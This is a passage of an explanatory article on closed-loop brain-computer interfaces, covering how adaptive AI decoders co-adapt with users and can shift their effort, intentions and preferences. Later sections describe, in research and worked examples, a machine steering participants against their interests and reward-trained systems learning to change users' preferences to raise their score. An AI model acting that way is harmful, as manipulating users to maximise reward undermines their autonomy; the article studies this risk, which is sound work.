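# Closed-loop brain-computer interfaces and user autonomy: how an adaptive AI decoder can change its user's brain activity, intentions and preferences

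## What a closed-loop brain-computer interface is and how it can influence its user

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands, text, feedback or stimulation. People with paralysis use BCIs to move a cursor, speak through a computer or grasp with a powered glove. A BCI is closed-loop when its output affects the brain signals it reads next. A cursor closes the loop if the user watches it, and so does an electrical pulse that quiets the brain activity that triggered it.

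The central component of the loop is the decoder, the algorithm that maps recorded signals to an estimate of what the user intends or feels. Decoders are increasingly built with machine learning, and some keep adapting during use. The user's brain adapts too, and engineers mostly welcome this mutual adaptation because it improves control. But it also raises the question of how far such a system can change what its users do, intend and prefer, and when those changes threaten their autonomy.

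### One turn of the loop

A woman with paralysis who wants to move a cursor to a target at the upper right of a screen might attempt a movement, such as pushing an imagined joystick with her thumb. Neurons in the motor areas of her cortex change their firing, and electrodes detect the change as voltage. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. His implant has 256 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second. Software counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold in each bin of 10 to 20 milliseconds, which gives a rough count of nearby nerve impulses.

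The decoder converts each bin of numbers into a velocity for the cursor. A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Card and colleagues started with a linear decoder and later switched to a recurrent neural network, which also uses recent bins. The computer then moves the cursor. When the woman sees it veer left, she pushes harder to the right, which changes the activity in her motor cortex and therefore the decoder's next input.

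The decoder's weights come from calibration, and calibration rests on an assumption about intention. A session in *BRAND*, a paper on a software platform for closed-loop experiments, shows how. For three minutes the cursor moved to targets by itself while a participant, T11, tried to follow it with his right thumb. The researchers fitted a linear decoder to that recording. T11 then steered the cursor with this decoder for four minutes, and they trained a neural network on the result. The network needed a correct answer for every moment, namely the velocity T11 intended. Nobody can measure that, so the researchers substituted

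intended velocity = (speed the first decoder put out) × (direction from cursor to target),

with zero once the cursor had arrived. Whatever T11 was really trying to do, the formula has him heading straight for the target.

In *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*, Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016) analyse this common practice as an algorithm learning to copy an expert who stands in for the real user. In a laboratory the stand-in does little harm, because the experimenter chose the target and the participant agreed to aim at it. At home there is no such target. Card and colleagues trained their speech decoder partly on everyday sentences that the man had confirmed as correct, using his confirmation in place of a direct reading of his intention.

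A decoder also loses accuracy after calibration, because the relation between recorded activity and movement shifts over minutes, days and sessions (Yuan, Shi and Wang, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces*). Many systems therefore update the decoder so that it learns the user's neural patterns while the user is still learning to control the system. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) calls this combined process co-adaptation.

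Closed-loop interfaces differ in how closely feedback guides the user's control. A person moving a cursor corrects its course within a fraction of a second. Card and colleagues describe their speech decoder as "quasi-open loop" because the man using it reads the words but does not steer each one as it forms. Over weeks, he can still learn which way of speaking works best for him.

### What the recordings can pick up

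How much a decoder can infer about someone depends first on how the brain activity is recorded. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to follow brain rhythms from one millisecond to the next, but the skull blurs the signal and each electrode sums the activity of a large patch of cortex. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood across the whole brain, including deep structures. The blood responds seconds after the neurons do, and the person has to lie in a scanner, so fMRI suits slow training sessions in a laboratory far better than daily control of a cursor. Lu and Miao's review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026) contrasts both methods with implanted electrodes, which can record single neurons but require surgery.

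Implants also differ in where they sit. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, sorts them into devices that penetrate the cortex, devices on its surface and devices inside a vein of the brain. The Chinese NEO system reads signals from just above the brain's outer membrane, according to Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*. The Stentrode, made by the US company Synchron, reaches the brain through the jugular vein and needs no opening in the skull. Its signal has an average bandwidth of 233 hertz, according to *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a report on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Card and colleagues look for nerve impulses between 250 and 5,000 hertz, so the recording from the vein stops roughly where the signal of individual neurons begins, and better AI can hardly restore the part that the electrode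 didn't record.

None of these methods gives access to thoughts in general. Yuan and colleagues argue that a decoder learns a projection of brain activity that is useful for one task, without recovering the process behind it. The man with ALS has electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and the decoder works on his attempts to speak. But electrode placement limits a decoder less than it seems to, because the same electrodes also picked up enough information about imagined hand movements to control his cursor.

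Some experiments on co-adaptation do not record the brain at all. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes one from the University of Washington, in which participants wore a strip of electrodes on the forearm and moved a cursor by tensing their muscles while the decoder adapted to them. The electrodes picked up the electrical activity that motor neurons produce in muscle, a technique called electromyography (EMG). The loop has the same parts as in a brain implant, and because it needs no surgery, researchers can recruit healthy volunteers and vary the decoder freely. Meta, which sells an EMG wristband, helped to fund the study through its research arm. However, a motor command reaches the forearm only after the brain and spinal cord have shaped it, and it acts through muscles that the person has used since birth. EMG experiments therefore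 provide a good deal of evidence about how people adjust to an adaptive decoder, but only indirect evidence about how the cortex reorganises.

### Three routes of influence

One way a closed-loop BCI can change its user's brain activity is through the user's own learning. Moving the cursor where it should go acts as a reward, so people learn to produce more of the activity that achieves this. The review *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) notes that this happens even when the decoder never changes. It adds that users of speech BCIs may gain control through activity that does not resemble ordinary speech, particularly when the feedback reinforces a narrow channel. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) reports that EEG activity is widespread over the cortex at first and becomes more focused with practice. Neurofeedback deliberately trains people to change their brain activity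 by showing them a signal computed from it. In decoded neurofeedback, the experimenter chooses which pattern earns the reward, often without telling the participant what it represents.

A different kind of influence comes after decoding, from an assistance layer, which is AI that predicts, completes, corrects or carries out what the user seems to want. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) gives the example of a robotic arm that reaches its target because the AI dominated the trajectory. The task score goes up, but it becomes unclear how much the user contributed. Milder forms are already in daily use. The man with ALS selects on-screen buttons with his eyes, and the software moves his gaze pointer towards the centre of the nearest button. When he speaks, the decoder estimates speech sounds every 80 milliseconds and language models turn them into the most likely sequence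 of words, which makes the output fluent even when it is wrong. For example, he rated a sentence about somebody creating a video game for killer whales only "mostly correct".

The third route requires no attempt by the user. The system reads a brain state, compares it with a target state and delivers a stimulus meant to bring it closer to the target. In adaptive stimulation, this is an electrical pulse. The simplest controllers stimulate when a signal passes a threshold, and more elaborate ones adjust the current continuously. Lu and Miao report that, in a group of 324 patients, an implant that detects the onset of seizures and interrupts them reduced seizures by a median of 82% after three years. They also cite one patient with severe depression who went into remission with a device that stimulated one brain region when it detected a mood-related rhythm in another. A system could also use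 pictures or sounds, trying several and keeping those that move the measured state toward the target.

In practice these routes mix, which makes results hard to interpret. If a speech BCI improves over a month, the user may have learned, the decoder may have updated, or the output may depend more on the language model's guesses. Some doubt remains even about the forearm experiment in Washington, which used no language model. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that the experiment's method recovers the joint behaviour of user and decoder but does not in general determine how the user adapts.

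### Four things that can change

To claim that a BCI "changed" its user can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

| What changes | In the cursor task | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural activity | The same attempted movement produces a different pattern of firing | Recordings from before and after training |
| The action performed | The cursor takes another path or lands on another target | A log of the system's output |
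| The intention | The user aims at a target they would not otherwise have chosen | A goal the user states before the system acts, with and without its influence |
| Lasting preferences | The user goes on favouring that kind of target | Choices weeks later, with the system switched off |

Each row needs its own evidence, because a change in one can occur without a change in the next. Neural activity can change while the action stays the same, because many patterns of firing produce the same cursor movement. Nagarajan cites co-adaptation studies in which a change in the decoder altered the user's effort but barely affected task performance. An action can change while the intention stays the same, as when an assistance layer bends the path of a robotic arm. Someone who picks a shorter word today because the decoder handles it well has changed a momentary intention, but that isn't evidence of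 how they will want to talk next year.

The man with ALS at first voiced his attempted speech, but over time he switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In test sessions, silent speech was faster but less accurate, with 96.5% of words correct against more than 99% for voiced speech. Card and colleagues suggest that different neural activity in the two modes may explain the gap. So the way he attempted speech changed, and his neural activity probably did too. The researchers had left the choice of strategy to him, and their data contain no evidence that he came to want to say different things. He marked about a quarter of 183,060 sentences as mostly correct and left them uncorrected, so a log of his sentences would be an imperfect record of what he meant.

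Lasting effects are plausible. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* reports that a year after surgery, 81.3% of the participants in a follow-up of NEO had significantly better use of their arms and hands without any external assistive device. This is a lasting change in ability, and separate evidence would be needed to show a lasting change in preferences.

### Sense of agency and autonomy

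A user might lose their sense of agency or their autonomy. The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action, and it can be mistaken. Autonomy means governing one's actions by intentions and values that one can recognise and endorse as one's own. Philosophers disagree about what such endorsement requires, but this rough definition is enough to show that a user can have one without the other.

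Suppose a woman chooses a film with a BCI cursor, and the assistance layer pulls the cursor towards whatever title the provider is promoting, too slightly for her to notice. She feels that she picked the film, but she would object if she found out how it happened. She has a sense of agency but lacks autonomy. The next day she tells the system to put on the news at seven every evening without asking her. When the news comes on, her mind is elsewhere and she has no sense of having caused it. Her autonomy is still intact, because the system is doing what she decided and still stands by.

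A questionnaire item such as "Did you feel in control?" measures a user's sense of agency. To learn about autonomy, researchers would also have to tell users how the result came about and ask whether they accept it.

### The devices in use in late 2026

Implanted BCIs for movement and speech are still rare. On 13 March 2026, China approved NEO, which helps people with spinal cord injuries move their hands. It was the first invasive BCI that any regulator had cleared for commercial sale. Surgeons implanted the first commercial unit on 13 July and had implanted 14 by 5 December. Yicai Global reports that around 120 people in China have lived with a BCI implant for more than a month, and that several hundred thousand or more patients use non-invasive BCIs.

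In the United States, comparable implants remain experimental. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, announced on 25 November that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies so far. Paradromics, a Texas company, announced in September that its first participant had used its implant for real-time speech, including a phone call with her grandchildren, and in October it received permission to recruit across the country. Synchron's first-generation device caused no serious harm to the brain or blood vessels in a year-long trial of six people, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*.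 On 12 November, however, the company paused enrolment for the second generation because of problems with a connecting lead. Huxiu reports that the FDA had not asked for the pause and that no safety hazard had been found. Consumers can already buy EEG headbands such as Muse, marketed as an aid to concentration, and EMG wristbands that control other devices.

AI is most prominent in the systems that restore speech. The system used by the man with ALS recognises speech sounds with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and retrains it in the background as he talks. A large language model helps to choose among candidate sentences. Synchron uses OpenAI's models to widen what its users can do, and Paradromics announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia on 23 November to work on decoding and speech. For now, the established implants that stimulate the brain, and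 so act on it most directly, use comparatively little AI. The FDA-approved epilepsy device in Lu and Miao's review responds when a signal crosses a threshold, and so does adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which is cleared for sale in Europe. The review's examples of machine-learned decoding, for stroke and spinal cord injury, are still at the research stage.

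## Mathematical models of a user and a decoder learning together

### The two-learner problem

An adaptive decoder learns from signals that its user is changing at the same time. Suppose a cursor keeps stopping short of its target. The user pushes harder, and the decoder's next update amplifies the signal more. If both correct for the whole error, the cursor overshoots, and both then correct in the other direction. Engineers call this the two-learner problem. The best adjustment for each learner depends on what the other does next, but the designer writes only the decoder's learning rule.

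Decoder adaptation alone is not enough for every user. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) cites an EEG study of 168 beginners using an adaptive decoder, 22% of whom could not achieve efficient control. The review also describes an experiment by Danziger and colleagues in which people steered an interface with their movements and struggled when it adapted rapidly, and a 2017 model by Müller and colleagues. Simulations with that model gave a range of learning rates within which user and decoder converge. Müller's team then tested the range with people who used a mouse to move a cursor along a line.

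A model of how the user and the decoder both learn can predict how each will eventually behave. If that outcome depends on settings the designer chose, the designer has some control over the user's behavior, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Two agents in one control problem

In 2013, Merel, Fox and colleagues treated the user and the decoder as two agents working on one control problem, in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*. At each moment the user intends a position for the cursor, the brain produces activity, electrodes pick up part of it, and the decoder moves the cursor, which the user sees. Leaving out the noise, the model has two equations:

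neural activity = A × (intended position) + B × (last cursor position)

new cursor position = F × (recorded activity) + G × (last cursor position)

The user can change A and B, which together make up the encoding (how an intention shows up in the recorded signals). The decoder's updates change F and G.

The decoder minimises the squared distance between the intended and decoded positions. The user minimises the same squared distance plus a penalty for the strength of the neural activity. Without that penalty, the neural signal in the model would grow without limit and drown out all noise, which is unrealistic. The best decoder is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, and the best encoding comes from a standard method for steering a system with little error and effort.

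When the two agents took turns updating in simulation, the error fell quickly and then levelled off. Merel and colleagues identify this end state as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent can improve its own objective by changing alone. There can be several equilibria, and runs that began with different random encodings ended with different encodings and moderately different final errors.

The team then tried a decoder that, at each update, predicted how the user would respond and fitted itself to that future encoding instead of the current one. Predicting one step ahead improved learning in the simulations, most clearly when the simulated user readily accepted changes in the decoder. Predicting further ahead did no better and sometimes did worse. The simulated users were ideal learners, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with real users. But it does show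 that designers can fit a decoder to the way they expect it to change its user.

In their 2015 paper on encoder-decoder optimisation, Merel and colleagues took this idea further. They argue that co-adaptation is one way of searching through all possible pairs of encoding and decoder, improving one member of the pair at a time. If engineers can search those pairs in advance, they can give the user the decoder from the best pair and keep it fixed, so that only the user has to learn. No co-adaptive process can end with a better pair, because the search has already covered them all.

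The argument holds only if the engineers know what the user is trying to achieve, how noisy each signal is and which encodings a person can learn. It also does not account for drift in the recorded signals.

Four people tested the idea with simulated brain signals. A motion sensor tracked their arms, and software turned the movements into six channels of artificial neural activity with added noise. In one condition, the channel for sideways movement of the right hand was noisy and the channel for vertical movement was clean. The precomputed decoder therefore relied mostly on vertical movement, so participants had to move a hand up and down to send the cursor left and right. They could do this after a few minutes of free practice, and in nearly all cases they hit more targets than with a decoder fitted to their natural movements. The exception was a condition in which two participants had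 happened to choose a movement with a clean signal. All four used the decoder fitted to their natural movements first, so practice could explain some of the gain, but two more people who alternated between the decoders also did better with the precomputed one.

So a decoder can steer its user without adapting, just by making one way of producing signals more successful than another. In this experiment, the participants changed how they moved, but their goal of getting the cursor to the target stayed the same.

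### A game in which both sides pay for effort

Madduri, Orsborn, Burden and colleagues at the University of Washington published a more general framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Gillam quotes Orsborn as saying that co-adaptive interface design had until then been "always ad hoc". Madduri's doctoral thesis, *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024), presents the mathematics and the experiment at length.

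The framework draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each learner minimises the tracking error plus a penalty on its own effort:

user's cost = tracking error + λ<sub>E</sub> × (size of the encoding)²

decoder's cost = tracking error + λ<sub>D</sub> × (size of the decoder's weights)²

User effort stands for the strength of the muscle or neural activity, and decoder "effort" stands for the size of the decoder's weights. A decoder with large weights turns a faint signal into a large cursor movement, while one with small weights needs a strong signal to do the same. The penalty λ<sub>D</sub> therefore discourages amplification. The designer chooses λ<sub>D</sub>, but λ<sub>E</sub> is a property of the user that nobody can set directly.

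A single function, the tracking error plus both penalties, has the same slope as the user's cost when the encoding changes and as the decoder's cost when the decoder changes. Game theorists call a game with such a function a potential game. The function is like a landscape in which the user can move only east or west and the decoder only north or south, each heading downhill. At a stationary point, the ground is level in both directions, so neither learner moves. The point is stable if the two return to it after a small push.

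### An illustration with one signal

The simplest version has one signal and one target at distance 1. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The user produces a signal of strength e, the decoder multiplies it by d, and the cursor travels a distance of de. With a penalty of a on the user's effort and b on the decoder's, the costs are:

user's cost = (1 − de)² + a·e²

decoder's cost = (1 − de)² + b·d²

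At a stationary point, a small change in e does not lower the user's cost and a small change in d does not lower the decoder's. This gives two conditions, d(1 − de) = ae and e(1 − de) = bd. Multiplying them gives (1 − de)² = ab, and dividing one by the other gives ae² = bd². Away from zero, the solution is:

de = 1 − √(ab)

e² = de·√(b/a)

Suppose that a is 0.04 and the designer raises b from 0.04 to 0.16.

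| Decoder penalty b | Distance the cursor travels (de) | User's effort (e²) | Decoder's amplification (d²) | User's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The cursor still covers 92% of the distance, so someone watching the screen would see little difference, but the remaining gap has doubled from 4% to 8% and the user's effort has nearly doubled. Performance depends on the product of e and d, while the way the work is divided between user and decoder depends on the ratio of the two penalties. By penalising the decoder more heavily for amplification, the designer has moved work to the user, who takes it on because the cursor would otherwise fall well short.

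The equations have two other stationary points. One is a mirror image in which e and d are both negative. The user pushes the "wrong" way and the decoder reverses it, so the result on the screen is the same. At the other, both are zero and nothing on the screen moves. In the example that point is unstable, since a slight push in the right direction is enough to make both learners move away from it. If the product of the penalties reached 1, it would be the only stationary point, because the penalty for effort would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

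Whether the pair converges also depends on how fast each side learns. In the model, each learner repeatedly changes its setting by its learning rate times the slope of its cost function. Madduri works out the case in which both penalties are 0.5. The pair then converges if both learning rates are between 0 and 1, and converges fastest when both are 0.5. In this case, neither learner's steps disturb the other's near the stationary point.

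With both penalties at 0.04, as in the first row of the table, the steps do interfere. By the same calculation, the pair settles only if the two learning rates add up to no more than about 1. A decoder with a rate of 0.7 would work for a user with a rate of 0.1 but become unstable for one with a rate of 0.5, because both would be correcting the same shortfall. A designer therefore can't tell whether a decoder's learning rate is safe without knowing something about how quickly the user learns.

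### The experiment with forearm muscles

The Washington team tested the framework on 14 people with an average age of 23 and no known movement disorders. Each wore a sheet of 64 electrodes over a muscle that bends the wrist back. The decoder turned the 64 signals into a cursor velocity, and the participant tried to keep the cursor on a target that moved unpredictably around the screen.

Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random decoder weights, so the participant had little control at first. About every 18 seconds, the software calculated the weights that would have minimised the decoder's cost over the latest stretch of data, then blended them with the old weights. Like the previous section's calibration methods, the calculation assumed that the participant wanted the cursor to move straight towards the target.

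The team varied three properties of the decoder, with two settings each. Every participant used all eight combinations in random order, took a five-minute break and then repeated them, for a total of 80 minutes of tracking.

| Property | Settings | What the model predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Each update kept 75% of the old decoder (slow) or 25% (fast) | A decoder that learns too fast disrupts convergence | Tracking improved more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001) |
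| Effort penalty | 100 or 1,000 | A higher penalty shrinks the decoder's weights and raises the user's effort, and the pair still converges | Decoder weights shrank (p < 0.001), estimated user effort rose (p < 0.05), and improvement in tracking did not differ significantly (p = 0.33) |
| Starting point | Random weights, all positive or all negative | The start decides which of two mirror-image solutions the pair reaches | Improvement did not differ significantly (p = 0.67), and the final encodings differed only slightly |

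The team had to estimate the users' encodings. For each 20-second stretch, it fitted a linear formula that predicted muscle activity from the target's position and speed and from the cursor's errors. Madduri checked the formulas by feeding the predicted muscle activity through the decoder and comparing the result with the real cursor. The average R² was 0.72 for position and 0.75 for velocity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scrambled data gave values below zero.

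The participants clearly learned. In all 14, the muscle activity that went with each direction of movement changed during a trial. These changes became smaller as the session went on, and tracking errors were lower in the second round of eight trials than in the first. The decoder began each trial from random weights, so the participants must have carried the improvement over from one round to the next.

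#### Learning rate

Users' encodings also changed less within a trial with the fast decoder than with the slow one, which suggests that the users could not keep up. Ideally, a user's encoding becomes the inverse of the decoder, so that the two cancel out and the cursor follows the target exactly. Users and decoders came closer to this ideal when the decoder was slow.

The result agrees with the model, but a mismatch in learning rates is not the only possible explanation. A fast decoder's weights also depend mostly on one short stretch of noisy muscle signals, and Madduri notes that slow adaptation may simply be less affected by random fluctuations. The team could not measure the users' learning rates in advance, so it varied only the decoder's. It had tried three rates in pilot tests and found that only the fastest impaired control. However, many of the best adaptive decoders for implanted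 electrodes update rapidly. Madduri suggests that the users of these decoders, who are more experienced, may learn at a different pace from beginners.

#### Effort penalty

The effect of the penalty comes closest to the worked illustration, because a setting inside the decoder changed users' effort without a significant difference in how much their tracking improved. The team had chosen two penalties that it expected to leave tracking error unaffected, so the result shows that such settings exist, but not that every change in the penalty is harmless to performance. "Effort" means the size of the weights in the estimated encoding, not fatigue or participants' own reports of strain. Waggoner's objection to the experiment's method matters most for this finding, which rests on that estimate.

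Users did not fully compensate for the change in the decoder, although the model predicted that they would. With the higher penalty, the cursor moved more slowly on average. When the decoder amplified more, some participants relaxed and kept the same cursor speed, some kept up their effort and went faster, and others did some of both. Madduri sorted participants into these groups by eye and suggests that the groups may reflect personal preferences. If so, the experiment revealed preferences that participants already had, and it gives no evidence that the decoder created them.

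Whether extra effort is a harm depends on what the user has agreed to. The thesis suggests tuning a decoder to make users work less when they need to save energy and more when they are trying to regain strength. On the second use, Gillam quotes Burden as saying that an interface could draw out muscle activity "that otherwise might be hard to command or instruct somebody to do". A patient in rehabilitation might welcome that, but the same setting would be harder to justify in a consumer wristband if nobody had told the wearer.

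#### Starting point

The model was least accurate about the effect of the decoder's starting weights. In its simplest form, it predicted that decoders with opposite starting weights would lead people to use their muscles in opposite ways. The team found only slight traces of the starting weights in the final pairs of encoding and decoder. Madduri attributes this to people's existing movement habits, which the equations leave out. Such habits would limit how much a decoder can reshape behaviour in one session, at least for muscles that people have used all their lives.

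### When the machine has a different goal

In the Washington framework, the user and decoder both have tracking error as a cost and conflict only over who does the work. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when the machine's cost differs more fundamentally from the person's. They ran three experiments with 20 new participants each. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended both on the participant's action and on a number that the machine chose and the participant could not see. No single outcome was best for both the participant's cost and the machine's.

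In the first experiment, the machine continually adjusted its number to lower its cost, at one of seven speeds. When it adjusted slowly, the person and the machine ended up near the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted quickly, the outcome shifted in the person's favour. If the machine reacts almost at once, the person can act as the leader, choosing a number and relying on how the machine will respond. The result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. So fast adaptation does not always hurt the user. However, the machine in this game adjusted a single number, whereas the forearm decoder had to fit 128 weights to noisy data.

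In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it and used that estimate to choose its best reaction rule. This also made the outcome better for the person and worse for the machine.

In the third experiment, the advantage shifted to the machine. The machine again responded by multiplying the person's action by a fixed factor, but it learned that factor by trial and error. It tried two slightly different factors in a pair of trials, compared its own costs and shifted towards the factor with the lower cost. Over repeated rounds, the participants' actions moved towards the point that was best for the machine, and their own costs rose. By the end, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible.

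The participants made no obvious mistake. Their actions were close to the best available given how the machine reacted, but the machine had changed which action was best. It did not need to infer what the participants wanted, because it learned only from their actions and how these affected its own objective. A system can therefore steer people against their interests without changing their goal.

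The experiment by Chasnov and colleagues is evidence about BCIs only by analogy. Participants used ordinary input devices and were told what to minimise, and the researchers deliberately gave the machine a conflicting objective. A commercial assistance layer might have such a conflict if its maker rewarded it for something other than the user's success, but we can't infer from the experiment how often that happens. The same kind of mathematics can also be used to help the user. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a controller that predicts a person's movements, for use in robots in physical contact with people. It remained stable and reduced human effort, and the team found that it could also modulate how people behaved.

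### What the models hold fixed

All these models take the user's goal as given. Merel and colleagues consider it a key feature of the training task that the decoder has access to the target and treats it as the user's intention. In the Washington framework, the target and the weight the user places on effort are both inputs to the equations. Only the encoding and the decoder can change. The models can therefore show how a decoder shapes a user's effort and encoding, but they contain no variable through which it could shape the user's desires.

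The models also simplify the learning itself. According to Madduri, they assume that the user learns at a constant rate, adjusts each signal channel independently and can tell which small change would lower their cost function. She calls the biological plausibility of the last assumption debatable. Madduri and colleagues add that current models explain little about how different kinds of feedback affect learning and cover only tasks with one or two dimensions of control. Speech involves far more dimensions.

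It is also uncertain how well the framework applies to the brain. It treats all recorded signals the same way, but the forearm experiment tested it only on muscles. The cortex may limit which new patterns a person can learn, and effort is harder to define when no muscle contracts. Madduri suggests that correlations between neurons may matter more in implanted interfaces, which experiments could test by recording brain activity during learning.

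To represent a preference shift, a model would need a rule for how the target, or the value the user places on reaching it, changes with use. In such a model, a decoder could reduce its loss either by following the user's goal more accurately or by shifting the goal to one that is easier to reach.

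## Why a system trained on its user's responses can learn to change them

### Two ways to raise the same score

A cursor decoder can be judged by whether the cursor reaches its target, but an assistance layer that suggests words, pictures or actions often has no target, so its designers need another measure of success. They might count how often the user accepts a suggestion, or measure a brain response that usually accompanies satisfaction. Either can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that score well.

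A system trained on its user's responses can raise its reward by offering what the user already wants or by changing the user to respond more strongly to whatever it offers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, say that a learner has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour can improve its performance. In this sense, a system can have an incentive to change its user even though nobody intended it and the system has nothing resembling a wish to manipulate.

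In a made-up example, a BCI shows its user one of two kinds of picture, A or B, in each round, and its reward is the strength of the user's brain response on a scale from 0 to 1. A, which the user endorses, always earns 0.6. B earns 0.5 at first, but each showing raises the next response to B by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.9.

| Rounds played | Total reward if the system always shows A | Total reward if it always shows B |
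|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A system that plans ten rounds ahead picks B from the start. A system that looks only one step ahead begins with A, because A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. But learning systems usually try other options now and then to see how they score. If this system happens to show B three times, B's score rises to 0.65, and the system chooses B from then on, without having planned to.

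The user may have come to like B, or the response to B may have grown through familiarity while the user would still choose A if asked. The reward rises in both cases, so the numbers don't show which has happened. The illustration assumes that repetition strengthens the response. If people tired of B, neither system would end up showing it.

### Preferences before and after the change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally. Reinforcement learning usually scores every action with one fixed reward function. The paper's model adds the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and lets the system's actions change it. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another.

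In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him produces a positive total from the third exposure onward. No way of running the system is best by the standards of both the original Bob, who would have wanted no conspiracy theories, and the converted Bob, who wants them all the time. Nothing in the model settles whose preferences the system should follow.

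The same thing happens with the two pictures if the response is a fair measure of preference. Ten rounds of A score 6.0 and ten rounds of B score 5.0 when measured by the user's responses at the start. When measured by the responses at the end, A still scores 6.0 but B scores 9.0.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The middle column below gives the result of applying each rule to the illustration, assuming the response to B stays at 0.5 unless the system shows B.

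| Preferences that count | Choice in the illustration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | B | Favours changing the user whenever later rounds repay the cost |
| The user's at the end | B | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user's at the start | A | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the user would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping the user to do better than that |
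| The user's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | A | Often permits only inaction |
| The user's at the present step alone | A, then B after three chance showings | Overlooks delayed harm |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Needs a value judgement that is hard to get right |
| All those the user could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Depends on what counts as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

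Siding with the user's original preferences can go badly wrong, even though it seems cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. By his original preferences, the assistant should still keep him working as a poet. The rule also fails if someone influenced the person's preferences before the system learned them, because the system then protects the influenced preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied strongly to a user's past preferences becomes misaligned as the world around the user changes.

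The last rule in the table favors neither side, but its result depends on what counts as inaction. If inaction means a blank screen that earns nothing, both A and B pass and the rule does not choose between them. If it means carrying on with A, B fails because it ranks lower under the user's initial preferences. For someone who speaks through an implant, switching the device off is hardly a neutral baseline. The decoder without its assistance layer might be a better one, but someone would still have to choose it.

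*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the size of the influence instead. Designers would estimate how far a user's preferences have shifted from what they would have been under a baseline system, then cap both the total shift and the shift at any one step. This would guard against fast, large changes. But it also needs a baseline, and the caps would apply equally to welcome and unwelcome changes.

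Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer to how to help someone whose wishes change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends in this position without a theory of how to do it. But people can ask their friends and reconsider, whereas a system's designers have to build an answer into the reward function before training starts.

### Why a short planning horizon is a weak safeguard

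One precaution is to build systems that don't plan ahead, and Carroll and colleagues find some support for it. They consider a system that maximizes the sum of a person's reactions as they occur, and that can permanently shift the person to preferences that allow a higher average reward. They prove that with a long enough planning horizon, the best policy always involves the shift. A shorter horizon can remove that incentive.

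Designing a system to ignore the future can also create other problems. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores later effects is most likely to promote it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason.

Krueger and colleagues show that designers can also misjudge how short-sighted their system is. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. In one of their tests, an agent chooses between two moves in each round. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The designers set the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate. Cooperation represents any action that gives up immediate reward to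 change future conditions, such as a user's tastes.

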